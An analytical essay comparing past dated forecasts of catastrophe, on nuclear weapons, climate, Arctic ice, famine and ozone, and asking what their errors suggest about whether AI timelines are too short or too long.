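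One reason for caution is that some years without nuclear war came close to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for launch. Scouras writes that Soviet rules required three senior officers to agree before using a nuclear weapon. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow.

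A tally of nuclear attacks records 1962 as a zero, the same as a year in which nothing happened. But the submarine incident doesn't give a probability by itself. The world may have survived by luck, since another officer might have agreed with Savitsky, or the rules may have worked, since they were meant to stop one frightened captain from acting alone. To turn near misses into a risk estimate, an analyst has to judge how likely each was to end in a nuclear explosion. Five incidents with a 2 per cent chance each add up to a risk of nearly 10 per cent, while five with a 0.1 per cent chance each add up to about half a per cent.

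Scouras argues that during the Cold War, close calls, accidents and false alarms were more likely to lead to nuclear use than a deliberate decision to gain some advantage. If so, strategists who spent those years studying planned surprise attacks were focused on a less likely route to war. Their forecasts could have been wrong about the cause of the risk even if they estimated its size correctly.

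Another problem, as with predictions of climate apocalypse, is that only survivors can look back. If a thousand planets each had a 50 per cent chance of a war that destroys civilisation within 80 years, about 500 would survive, and historians on every one would find 80 years without such a war. If the risk were 1 per cent, about 990 would survive, and their historians would find the same record.

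Survival is still some evidence. Someone in 1945 who thought nuclear war was 99 per cent likely by 2025 should have expected not to live to check, and would have good reason to reconsider on finding the world intact. People disagree about how much weight to give survival, since they could not have lived to observe the alternative. Near misses help because they leave witnesses, but the record of them is biased in a similar way, since the incidents most likely to escalate are also the least likely to leave anyone to study them.

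Allison's forecast of a terrorist bomb and Snow's of accidental explosions can't be excused on the grounds that nobody would have been left to see them come true, since billions of people would probably have survived.

### Did the warnings work?

Another defence of these forecasters is that governments acted on their warnings. The partial test ban came months after Kennedy spoke, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to build the bomb, took effect in 1970. McNamara's memo was titled "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", so he had considered in advance how a treaty might change the outcome. American intelligence had suggested in 1957 that even a first step toward disarmament could temporarily discourage more countries from becoming nuclear states. The defence is therefore more credible for these forecasters than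 for Paul Ehrlich, who had said that no emergency programme could prevent mass famine.

However, many countries on the lists already had reasons not to build nuclear weapons. A 1960 American intelligence estimate said that West Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan would rather cooperate with the United States than build their own. Beaton and Maddox described similar restraint before either treaty existed. Kennedy's range would therefore probably have been too high even without the treaties, though they may have increased the error. Sweden would be a good test of the treaties' effect, because Swedes were still arguing in 1962 over whether to build a bomb. A historian could search government records for signs that the treaties helped settle the argument.

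Allison can also argue that governments acted to prevent an attack. The United States and its allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and secured or removed nuclear material in many countries. Both candidates in the 2004 presidential election called nuclear terrorism the most serious threat to American security, and Barack Obama had read Allison's book before he became president. But some of the most important measures came before the book, so they can't explain why its 2004 forecast failed. Al-Qaeda had already lost its Afghan headquarters, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the nuclear weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

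Allison's second forecast is also hard to reconcile with this defence. His first was a 51 per cent chance over the ten years from 2004, or about 7 per cent a year. His second, made at the end of 2017, was a 51 per cent chance by the end of 2024, or about 10 per cent a year. He did think that some dangers had grown, such as North Korea's arsenal and the collapse of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia. But someone who believed that prevention had kept his first forecast from coming true would normally have lowered the yearly risk in his second.

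### Where the estimates stand now

Allison conceded that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy". He added that it mattered little whether the chance of an attack was 51 or 15 per cent, because the consequences would be devastating and the precautions were cheap. That may be true of locking up nuclear material, but the probability matters more when the measures are expensive. In a 2005 paper that Baxter and colleagues quote, Edieal Pinker noted that most of Lugar's experts had put the risk of a nuclear attack between 10 and 50 per cent. A 50 per cent risk would justify spending five times as much on defence as a 10 per cent risk.

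Better numbers are hard to get. Scouras reviewed estimates of the chance of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism and found that they differed widely. Most were one person's judgement without formal analysis, and he thought the rest used very simple methods. He argued that a new survey should ask experts for their assumptions and uncertainty as well as a single figure.

Some of the latest warnings come without probabilities, as does the Doomsday Clock they accompany. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described 88 hours of fighting, involving nuclear threats, between India and Pakistan the previous May. It also said that nobody knew what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites.

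The spread of nuclear weapons is a worry again too. The Bulletin reported that European countries were discussing nuclear deterrence without the United States, and that South Korea and Japan had begun similar discussions. The case for restraint in 1960 depended on American protection, so doubts about that protection are a reason to expect more nuclear states. These doubts don't yet amount to a forecast, and Japan, which was already on McNamara's list in 1963, still has no nuclear weapons.

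## What separates forecasts that understated from those that overstated?

Robert McNamara's 1963 list of likely nuclear powers was four times too long, even though he wrote it for the president rather than the public. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise, written for governments and the public, left out the acceleration in ice flow that worried many glaciologists. McNamara and the IPCC both took the dangers seriously, so an outsider can't infer from forecasters' concern about a danger whether they will overstate or understate it.

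The difference has four common explanations. Advocates may exaggerate to win support, and review panels may tone forecasts down. Forecasters who overstate may have overlooked how people adapt to a danger. Popular audiences may reward whoever sounds most alarming. The table shows these features alongside the direction of error. The IPCC has two rows because its record on temperature differs so much from its older record on ice.

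| Kind of forecast | Quantity or event | Process | Author | Human response modelled? | Outside pressure | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC projections | Global temperature | Physical | Reviewed panel | Assumed in scenarios | Accusations of alarmism | No clear lean |
| IPCC projections before 2013 | Loss of ice sheets | Physical | Reviewed panel | Assumed in scenarios | Accusations of alarmism | Understated |
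| Dated climate warnings | Ice-free Arctic summer | Physical | Individuals and small teams | No | Press interest in early dates | Overstated |
| UN population projections | World population in 2000 | Mostly social | Official demographers | Partly, as falling birth rates | Little public attention | Slightly overstated |
| Population-bomb forecasts | Mass famine | Mostly social | Individuals | Considered but discounted | Television and book sales | Greatly overstated |
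| Dated nuclear forecasts | New nuclear states, nuclear attacks | Social | Individuals, surveys and agencies | Imitation more than restraint | Cold War rivalry, disarmament politics | Mostly overstated |

### Does advocacy tilt a forecast?

Advocating for a cause does not always lead people to exaggerate. Climate scientists did not overstate warming, and they understated ice-sheet loss. People who were not campaigning against a danger have also overstated it. In 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. The agencies were not part of the disarmament movement, though they may have had other reasons to stress the Soviet threat.

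Forecasts from people with the opposite interest provide another check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared projections by scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, with observed warming up to 2019. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications and found 12, dated 1977 to 2003, that gave both future temperatures and the forcing behind them. These contained 16 projections, which they assessed with the same two tests that Hausfather and colleagues had applied to academic models.

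The company's scientists projected about as much warming as academic and government scientists did. Their projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03 °C for 18 academic and government projections (margins are two standard errors). Ten of the company's 16 projections matched observed temperatures, and 12 did after the correction for forcing. Of the six that failed on temperature alone, four were too cool and two were too warm, which is too small a sample to show a bias in either direction.

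This is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups. Exxon's scientists took four of the 16 projections from outside researchers and developed 11 of the other 12 with academic co-authors. Only one projection, from 1982, seems to have been entirely the company's own work. It tracked the observed warming well but narrowly failed the formal test. Two of the 18 comparison projections were also among the 16, although removing them made almost no difference.

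The researchers also had a stake in the result. Supran and Oreskes had given expert input in some lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, according to the University of Miami's record of their paper. But the researchers used a published method, and a critic of Exxon had little to gain from making its scientists look competent, except to show that its executives knew better than they claimed.

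In 1999, however, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". So Exxon's interest affected what its leaders told the public much more than what its scientists calculated. An advocate's interest could work the same way, because a modeller who wants lower emissions still has to publish the equations, while a campaigner quoting the result can pick the highest figure.

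### Panels and lone forecasters

Arctic sea ice provides the closest comparison between a panel and individuals, because both forecast the same thing. In the early 2010s, climate models of the kind the IPCC relied on had understated the decline in September ice and were on average about 30 years behind observations. Maslowski and Wadhams expected the ice to be gone by about 2016, which overstated the decline that followed.

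In IPCC reports, lead authors combine text and data from contributing authors and respond to comments from expert reviewers (Herrando-Pérez, 2019). A forecast of an ice-free summer by 2016 would have had to satisfy specialists like Mark Serreze, who thought it extremely unlikely. A panel can therefore remove forecasts that most specialists reject, whether or not its members dislike dramatic claims.

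However, the comparison is imperfect because the two sides also used different methods. The IPCC relied on physical models, and Maslowski's team extended a recent trend. A large panel extending the same trend might also have arrived at a date near 2016.

Temperature projections suggest that a forecast's method matters more than whether a panel produced it. Most of the projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested came from individual researchers or small teams before the IPCC existed, and the set as a whole tended neither to overstate nor to understate warming. John Sawyer projected warming to 2000 quite accurately without a panel. Journals and colleagues had reviewed much of this work, but nobody had to negotiate a common text.

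Asking many experts doesn't guarantee a moderate forecast either. Nearly all the experts in Richard Lugar's 2005 survey expected too many new nuclear states. They filled in the questionnaire separately, so nobody had to defend a number to a sceptical colleague. But a meeting might not have helped if everyone there expected proliferation to spread from country to country.

### What the forecasters left out

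United Nations demographers and Paul Ehrlich disagreed very little about the size of the population boom. The UN's medium projection from 1968 was about 6.5 billion people in 2000, and Ehrlich's doubling time implied about 6.4 billion. The actual number was about 6.1 billion.

Ehrlich's famine forecast failed because it depended on predicting what farmers, traders and governments would do. The demographers did not attempt this, so their better record doesn't show that they would have done it well. Comparing Ehrlich's growth rate with his famine forecast is more informative, because both appeared in the same book, written by the same campaigner for the same readers. The growth rate gave a population for 2000 that was about 5 per cent too high. The famine forecast was at least 40 times too high, even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million deaths.

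A small error about how people respond can reverse a forecast. Suppose a country's need for food grows by 2 per cent a year. If a forecaster assumes that harvests will grow by 1 per cent, then after 30 years the country has

(1.01 ÷ 1.02)³⁰ ≈ 0.74

of the food it needs per person, assuming it began with just enough. If farmers instead manage 2.5 per cent, the ratio is (1.025 ÷ 1.02)³⁰ ≈ 1.16. A shortage of about a quarter becomes a surplus of about a sixth because of one and a half percentage points of growth.

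The Effective Altruism Forum post *What's the track record of secular eschatology?* suggests that past fears "consistently discount the likelihood that someone will fix the problem". Ehrlich, for example, knew about the new grains but thought they would do too little. Nuclear forecasters also considered how governments would respond to one another, but they mostly expected governments to copy their rivals and paid less attention to those that could build a bomb and preferred not to. The post also asks how much depended on Norman Borlaug, since someone else might have bred similar wheat if he had not. If so, Ehrlich's forecast was poor even for someone who could not have foreseen Borlaug.

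Adaptation can't explain the missed dates for an ice-free Arctic, because nobody intervened to preserve the ice. The forecasters' method left out physical processes that slowed the melting, including the natural variability of the oceans and perhaps the greater thickness of the remaining ice. For the ice sheets, the IPCC's modellers left out a process that speeds up the loss, and their projections were too low.

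Whether a forecast understates or overstates a danger therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the process it left out would have made the danger larger or smaller. Human responses usually make it smaller, since people try to avoid disasters, which may be why forecasts of social catastrophe have so often been too alarming. But people can also make a danger worse, as when one country's arms build-up provokes another's, and a forecast that left out such a reaction would understate the danger.

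This rule is much easier to apply in hindsight, because nobody can list every process a forecast has missed. It would still have helped in some of these cases. The IPCC's 2007 report stated that its range excluded faster ice flow, and Ehrlich described the new grains in 1968. A reader of either could have asked which way the result would move if the forecaster was wrong about that process.

### The pull of an audience

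Ehrlich was bolder in his 1970 television interview with CBS News than in his 1968 book. He was arguing for the same cause in both, so the audience is a plausible reason for the difference, though he may also have become more worried between the two.

Audiences can also choose among forecasters without changing what any of them says. Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970, dated on average about 20 years ahead, according to a copy of their university's announcement in *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left*. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Michie, 2021) quotes Fischbeck's complaint that many of the forecasts whose dates had passed "never admitted to any uncertainty about the date". Rode and Fischbeck found that readers were more likely to see the forecasts that admitted no uncertainty online.

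Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, describes how forecasts can become overstated in stages. Intellectuals first show that a danger is possible under certain assumptions. Some then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and finally journalists, activists and novelists retell the story without the assumptions. This fits the history of ice-free Arctic forecasts, where a newspaper headline left out Maslowski's condition about the rate of melting. But the essay illustrates its argument with examples and doesn't count forecasts. It also mentions that when Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it, ordinary people took almost no interest.

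What a speaker wants from an audience matters as much as the audience's size. Forecasts can also be too alarming without a popular audience. McNamara's list and the intelligence estimate of Soviet missiles were secret, and Maslowski's team gave the 2016 date in an academic review. Exxon's executives had a public platform and used it to reassure people.

### Tetlock's test of expert judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited forecasters first and then waited to see who was right, whereas most collections of failed forecasts start with a failure and look for its cause. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports about 20 years of results from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists and intelligence analysts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the number of forecasts at about 28,000. *The peculiar blindness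 of experts* (2019) gives 82,361 probability estimates, which is consistent with most forecasts needing three estimates each.

*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, explains how Tetlock tested experts' forecasts. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or becoming stronger, and the expert divided the probability among them. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how well the stated probabilities match what happens, so events given a 10 per cent chance should occur about 10 per cent of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the expert separates events that happen from those that don't. Someone who gives every outcome its long-run average frequency can be perfectly calibrated but still discriminate badly.

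The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that things experts were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time.

An expert's style of thinking was the best guide to their accuracy. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished *hedgehogs*, who explain many different events with one big idea, from *foxes*, who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes did better than chance and hedgehogs did worse. The gap was especially large for long-term forecasts, according to a summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*. Expertise even seemed to hurt hedgehogs, who forecast worse in their own fields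 than outside them, according to the blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

These results measure accuracy more than the direction of error. Tetlock found that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists overall. A hedgehog whose big idea is that technology solves everything will err in the opposite direction from one who expects ecological collapse. But hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes did, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's book by the investment researcher Steve LeCompte. When forecasters expect change for the worse, overpredicting it means overstating the harm. The IPCC made the opposite error in its early projections for Antarctica, where it expected the ice sheet to stay much as it was.

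Extrapolation misled both Ehrlich and Maslowski, but Tetlock's "more of the same" rules succeeded because they mostly projected modest continuations of recent events. The cautious version of these rules did better than the aggressive one. Maslowski's team, by contrast, extended about a decade of unusually steep decline to a state nobody had ever observed.

Tetlock's data also help to explain when a panel should work. Hedgehogs were poor forecasters individually, but the average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. It beat 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70 per cent of foxes. Collins attributes this to the hedgehogs' extreme errors balancing out, which requires hedgehogs with different big ideas. Averaging forecasts from 50 people who all wrongly expect the same famine would leave the error in place, as may have happened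 with Lugar's question about new nuclear states.

Hedgehogs were also slower to learn from their misses. After a wrong forecast, they changed their views by 19 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, while foxes changed theirs by 59 per cent. Many experts said they had been nearly right, or right but early, or had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side. Ehrlich said he had been right but early, and Graham Allison came close to the "right mistake" defence when he said it hardly mattered whether the chance of nuclear terrorism was 51 or 15 per cent.

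Calling Ehrlich a hedgehog is not enough to explain his error. Tetlock classified his experts by their answers to a questionnaire about how they thought, whereas anyone who labels Ehrlich today already knows that he was wrong. Tetlock's study covered politics and economics, so it applies better to famine and nuclear weapons than to melting ice. His experts also answered anonymously with little at stake, unlike campaigners who risk their reputations in public.

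### Too few cases, and famous ones

The table's six rows are not six independent tests. Ehrlich is linked to more than one cause. In the announcement that Michie reposted, Rode mentioned him when discussing the apocalyptic climate predictions, and Palladium says he was later a chief organiser of the campaign to publicise nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause famine. The two IPCC rows come from the same institution and share many models.

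With so few cases, a useless explanation can easily fit. Suppose each case has a 50 per cent chance of matching an explanation that is in fact worthless. With only three independent cases, it will fit all three one time in eight. Someone who tries four such explanations has a

1 − (7 ÷ 8)⁴ ≈ 41 per cent

chance that at least one fits perfectly. The table can rule out a claim such as "advocates always exaggerate", since one clear counterexample is enough, but it can't show reliably how much each feature contributes.

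The choice of cases is a larger problem. People still discuss *The Population Bomb* partly because it failed so badly. Michie reports that all 48 of the apocalyptic forecasts that had expired by the end of 2020 were wrong, but if one had come true, nobody could have compiled the list. The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum recognised this problem and asked readers for examples of dangers that people had been right to worry about.

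One of the blogger algon33's examples is the fear that machines would put textile workers out of work. Machines did, though critics of alarm often laugh at the people who feared it. Such cases show that a list of "failed" warnings can contain accurate ones, though algon33 concedes that many of the feared consequences did not follow. Most of the warnings were also too vague to score.

Interwar warnings about bombing were partly right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The war came within seven years and bombers destroyed much of several cities, but civilisation survived. Palladium puts the war's death toll at around 7 per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Baldwin's warning can count as a gross overstatement or as a correct forecast that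 cities would be bombed.

### Ozone loss over Antarctica

Ozone loss over Antarctica turned out worse than scientists had warned. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Rowland campaigned publicly for restrictions on CFCs, and manufacturers disputed the science. If advocacy and a popular audience were the main causes of overstatement, we would expect Rowland to have overstated the danger.

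Estimates of the damage rose and fell over the next decade as chemists revised their measurements. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the world's ozone. It raised the estimate to over 16 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to between 2 and 4 per cent by 1984. Someone reviewing the record that year could reasonably have concluded that the first warnings had been too alarming.

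In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Halley station had fallen by about a third or more since the early 1970s. No published model had predicted this. Modellers had included reactions between gases but left out reactions on polar cloud particles, which convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns. As with the ice sheets, the forecasts understated the danger because they omitted a process that increased it.

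Whether the 1984 estimates understated ozone loss still depends on the quantity scored. They have so far been about right for the global average, which fell by only a few per cent, but they severely understated the loss in the Antarctic spring. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut CFC production before the long-run estimates could be tested.

Ozone is also a hand-picked case, famous because the warnings about it proved right. Adding it to the table corrects for a list made up mostly of failures, but doesn't tell us how often warnings succeed. To find that out, an analyst would need to select warnings by a rule, like the one Hausfather and colleagues used for temperature projections, before checking which came true. The rule could be to take every dated environmental warning given to the US Congress in 1975.

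## Do these precedents predict which way AI timelines err?

People on both sides of the argument over AI timelines cite older warnings. Some point to Paul Ehrlich and conclude that the AI safety community expects transformative AI too soon, while others point to climate science and conclude that researchers fear sounding alarmist, so AI may arrive sooner than they say.

### The argument from Ehrlich

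Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Applied to timelines, the argument runs like this:

1. Movements that urge action against a coming disaster predict it too soon, as Ehrlich did.
2. The AI safety community is a movement of this kind.
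3. Its timelines are therefore probably too short.

The AI safety community clearly urges action against a danger, but the claim that such movements predict disaster too soon is only partly true. It fits Ehrlich and most of the nuclear forecasts that gave a date, but not projections of global temperature, which had no clear bias in either direction even though many climate scientists press for lower emissions.

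Yudkowsky is also an awkward example, because most of the statements the essay quotes from him are about risk rather than dates. He wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone dies, which doesn't predict when anyone will build one. He came closest to giving a date when he said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. That implies serious danger before about 2028, but "a fair chance" doesn't specify a probability, and he has generally refused to give a timeline.

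Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year supports a better point in the essay. Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people accept that their reason for expecting the end was wrong. Pessimists Archive predicted that Yudkowsky would never name a year.

Some people who worry about AI have given dates by which their views can be tested. In August 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he was 90 per cent confident human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. That forecast will have failed if human-level AI has not arrived by 2043. A 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, suggested an earlier test. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that the community rethink its focus on doom if little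 has changed by then. A friend of the writer had compared AI warnings to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise for ever.

A reader replied that 2028 was too early for such a test, because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. The writer had also foreseen that supporters of a failed forecast might call it self-defeating, so he asked them to do what Ehrlich's defenders never did and decide beforehand how to tell a warning that worked from one that was wrong.

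Some American officials dismissed AI forecasts before any of the forecast dates had passed. After OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many users, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. But one disappointing model can't refute a forecast for the 2030s. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, told the same interviewer that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". He may be right about the danger, but people who publish early dates should still be judged on the accuracy of those dates.

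### The argument from climate science

The opposite argument starts from the idea of Brysse and colleagues that scientists err on the side of least drama:

1. Scientists who fear looking alarmist publish milder forecasts than the evidence supports.
2. AI researchers have the same fear.
3. Their published timelines are therefore probably too long.

The climate record only partly supports the claim about scientists, because missing physics explains much of the IPCC's error on ice loss, and the IPCC's temperature projections were not consistently too high or too low.

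There is better evidence that AI researchers have been reluctant to discuss extreme possibilities. The computer scientist David Krueger wrote in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that his colleagues dismissed the danger mainly for cultural and historical reasons. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, he wrote, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence.

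That reluctance may have weakened since. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design still better ones. All but two of the 25 were willing to discuss or speculate about an explosion, and one scientist at an AI company defended the related word "singularity" even "though it is mocked". However, they spoke anonymously, and the team had invited 182 people, so those who find the subject embarrassing may not have taken part.

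Bengio says that until 2023 he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He had read Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI and understood the argument, but kept "looking the other way" because he wanted to believe his work was good for the world. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, impressed him more and more over the following months, and he cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years.

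Bengio's account shows how a researcher's attachment to his work can lengthen his AI timeline. But Bengio believed his earlier estimate rather than hiding a shorter one, and he does not attribute it to a fear of looking alarmist. Nobody can yet say which of his estimates was more accurate.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes something closer to deliberate understatement. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner at which he urged other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest answer was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought the process could start in as little as three years.

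Soares's second example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. He advised friends who were drafting it to say openly that AI could cause human extinction. They did not, and after the governor vetoed the bill, one of them thought a milder version might have passed. Soares was promoting a book when he wrote this, and people in his community disagree about how common such timidity is. But both stories are about how bad the outcome might be, and neither involves someone publicly giving a later date for transformative AI than they privately expected.

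A researcher could have reasons to publish a later date than she believes. A very early date can make her look like an extremist or like she is asking for funding, and it might encourage companies or governments to race. But nobody has shown that these motives have shifted published dates by any particular amount.

Caution can also push a forecast in either direction. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on his 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and prepare for it. An AI researcher who shares Fermi's idea of caution will tend to publish late dates, and one who shares Szilard's will draw attention to early ones. The AI safety community mostly agrees with Szilard, so the climate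 argument probably applies better to other AI researchers.

### Which past cases count?

Both arguments depend heavily on the choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised the argument that AI will be fine because past panics came to nothing. He pointed out that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Someone who cites overpopulation as a false alarm would need to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had.

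Alexander found the same fault in an argument he liked. Russell often mentions that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but then realised it was a single example of somebody being wrong.

His most useful point is that a past warning picked *because* it failed is almost no evidence about warnings in general, since everybody already knew that at least one had failed. A past warning picked at random would be slight evidence.

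*Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), a blog post about Ehrlich's later prediction that civilisation would almost certainly collapse within decades, accepts that his earlier failures did not prove him wrong this time. It still treats them as a reason for scepticism, because he might be relying on the same false premises. This is a good reason to doubt Ehrlich, but it applies to AI forecasters only if they share one of his premises or methods. A reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly demanded that anyone arguing by analogy at least use close analogies.

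*The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, re-examines old warnings that critics like to mock. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, had compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Opponents of coffee houses had warned that these places would breed rebellion, which they did, though algon33 concedes that people predicted the destruction of society when they should have predicted rebels. If that pattern is typical, past alarmists were often right about the kind of harm and wrong about its size. The pattern is little help in judging timelines, because these warnings seldom had dates.

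Critics of AI alarm don't always choose Ehrlich as their precedent. In 2023 many AI scientists and company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls climate change "a much more accurate analogy" because AI, like fossil fuels, is widely used and very beneficial. Given how temperature projections turned out, anyone who accepts this comparison can't assume that warnings about AI are exaggerated.

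We can also compare AI timelines with forecasts about whether a large technical programme will succeed. Ehrlich predicted that farmers would fail to grow enough food, whereas people with short AI timelines predict that engineers will succeed. American intelligence agencies first underestimated Soviet engineers, expecting their first atomic bomb years later than it came, and then overestimated them, expecting far more long-range missiles than they built. AI researchers have a worse reputation, and Field and colleagues note that AI is known for failing to deliver on huge promises.

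### How AI timelines resemble the earlier forecasts

The choice of reference class can produce almost any answer, so it is more useful to compare the features of AI timelines with those of earlier forecasts, whatever their subject.

| Feature | AI timelines | Earlier forecasts with this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Mostly individuals and small teams | Famine and ice-free Arctic: too alarming. Early temperature projections: no clear lean |
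| What is forecast | An event by a date | Famine, ice-free Arctic, terrorist bomb: too alarming |
| Method | Often an extended trend | Ice-free Arctic: too alarming. World population in 2000: about right |
| Processes left out | Often slowdowns, sometimes AI speeding up research | Error depends on what was left out |
| Review | Seldom by a panel that includes sceptics | Ice-free Arctic: too alarming |

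Most of the table suggests that AI timelines are too short. But the ice-free Arctic appears in four of the five rows, so the table provides much less evidence than five separate precedents would.

Gregg Easterbrook, an American journalist, blames Ehrlich's error on what he calls the "Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend", the assumption that a trend will continue unaltered far into the future. His other example is predictions that the world would run out of oil. AI forecasters also extend trends. One popular measure is the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, in human working time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length had doubled roughly every seven months. In 2025 the best systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and half the time on tasks of 2.5 hours.

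Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. Starting from 25 minutes, the length has to grow 384-fold, which takes

log₂(384) ≈ 8.6 doublings.

At seven months per doubling, that takes five years, so the date is 2030. If the length doubled every four months, the date would be 2028. A forecaster who required only 50 per cent success would start from 2.5 hours and need six doublings, which gives late 2028 or 2029 at the slower rate and 2027 at the faster one. All four dates come from the same kind of extrapolation, but they depend on the growth rate and success rate chosen, much as Maslowski's Arctic forecast depended on the choice of years. These four dates are closer together than his were.

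Extending a trend can produce a forecast that is too slow or too fast, depending on what the trend leaves out. Limits on data, chips, electricity and investment could slow AI down. Developers already train models on nearly as much high-quality text as the public internet holds. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, and the largest training runs of 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that chips and power would probably not prevent growth from continuing at current rates until 2030 if investors kept investing, but they considered future investment a major uncertainty.

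Adoption could take longer than invention. Medical AI systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. These delays matter for forecasts of transformative AI, which has to change the world rather than just pass tests. Leaving them out will make a forecast too early, though leaving out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research may make it too late.

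Ehrlich expected famine because he underestimated what plant breeders and farmers could do. Pessimists Archive takes his failure to mean that people can "innovate out of resource scarcity". But if innovation overcomes shortages of data, chips and electricity, it will bring transformative AI sooner. So although Ehrlich's resemblance to AI campaigners suggests that AI timelines are too short, the reason for his mistake suggests that they could be too long. Governments could still delay AI with rules or pauses, which would make timelines that ignored them too early.

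### Who gains from an early date?

Exxon's executives disparaged climate projections because the projections threatened their business. Leaders of AI companies, however, can gain from short timelines, because promising very powerful AI within a few years helps attract investors. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that managing investors' expectations was essential. He was explaining why they would release their best models, but the same need gives them a reason to promise rapid progress.

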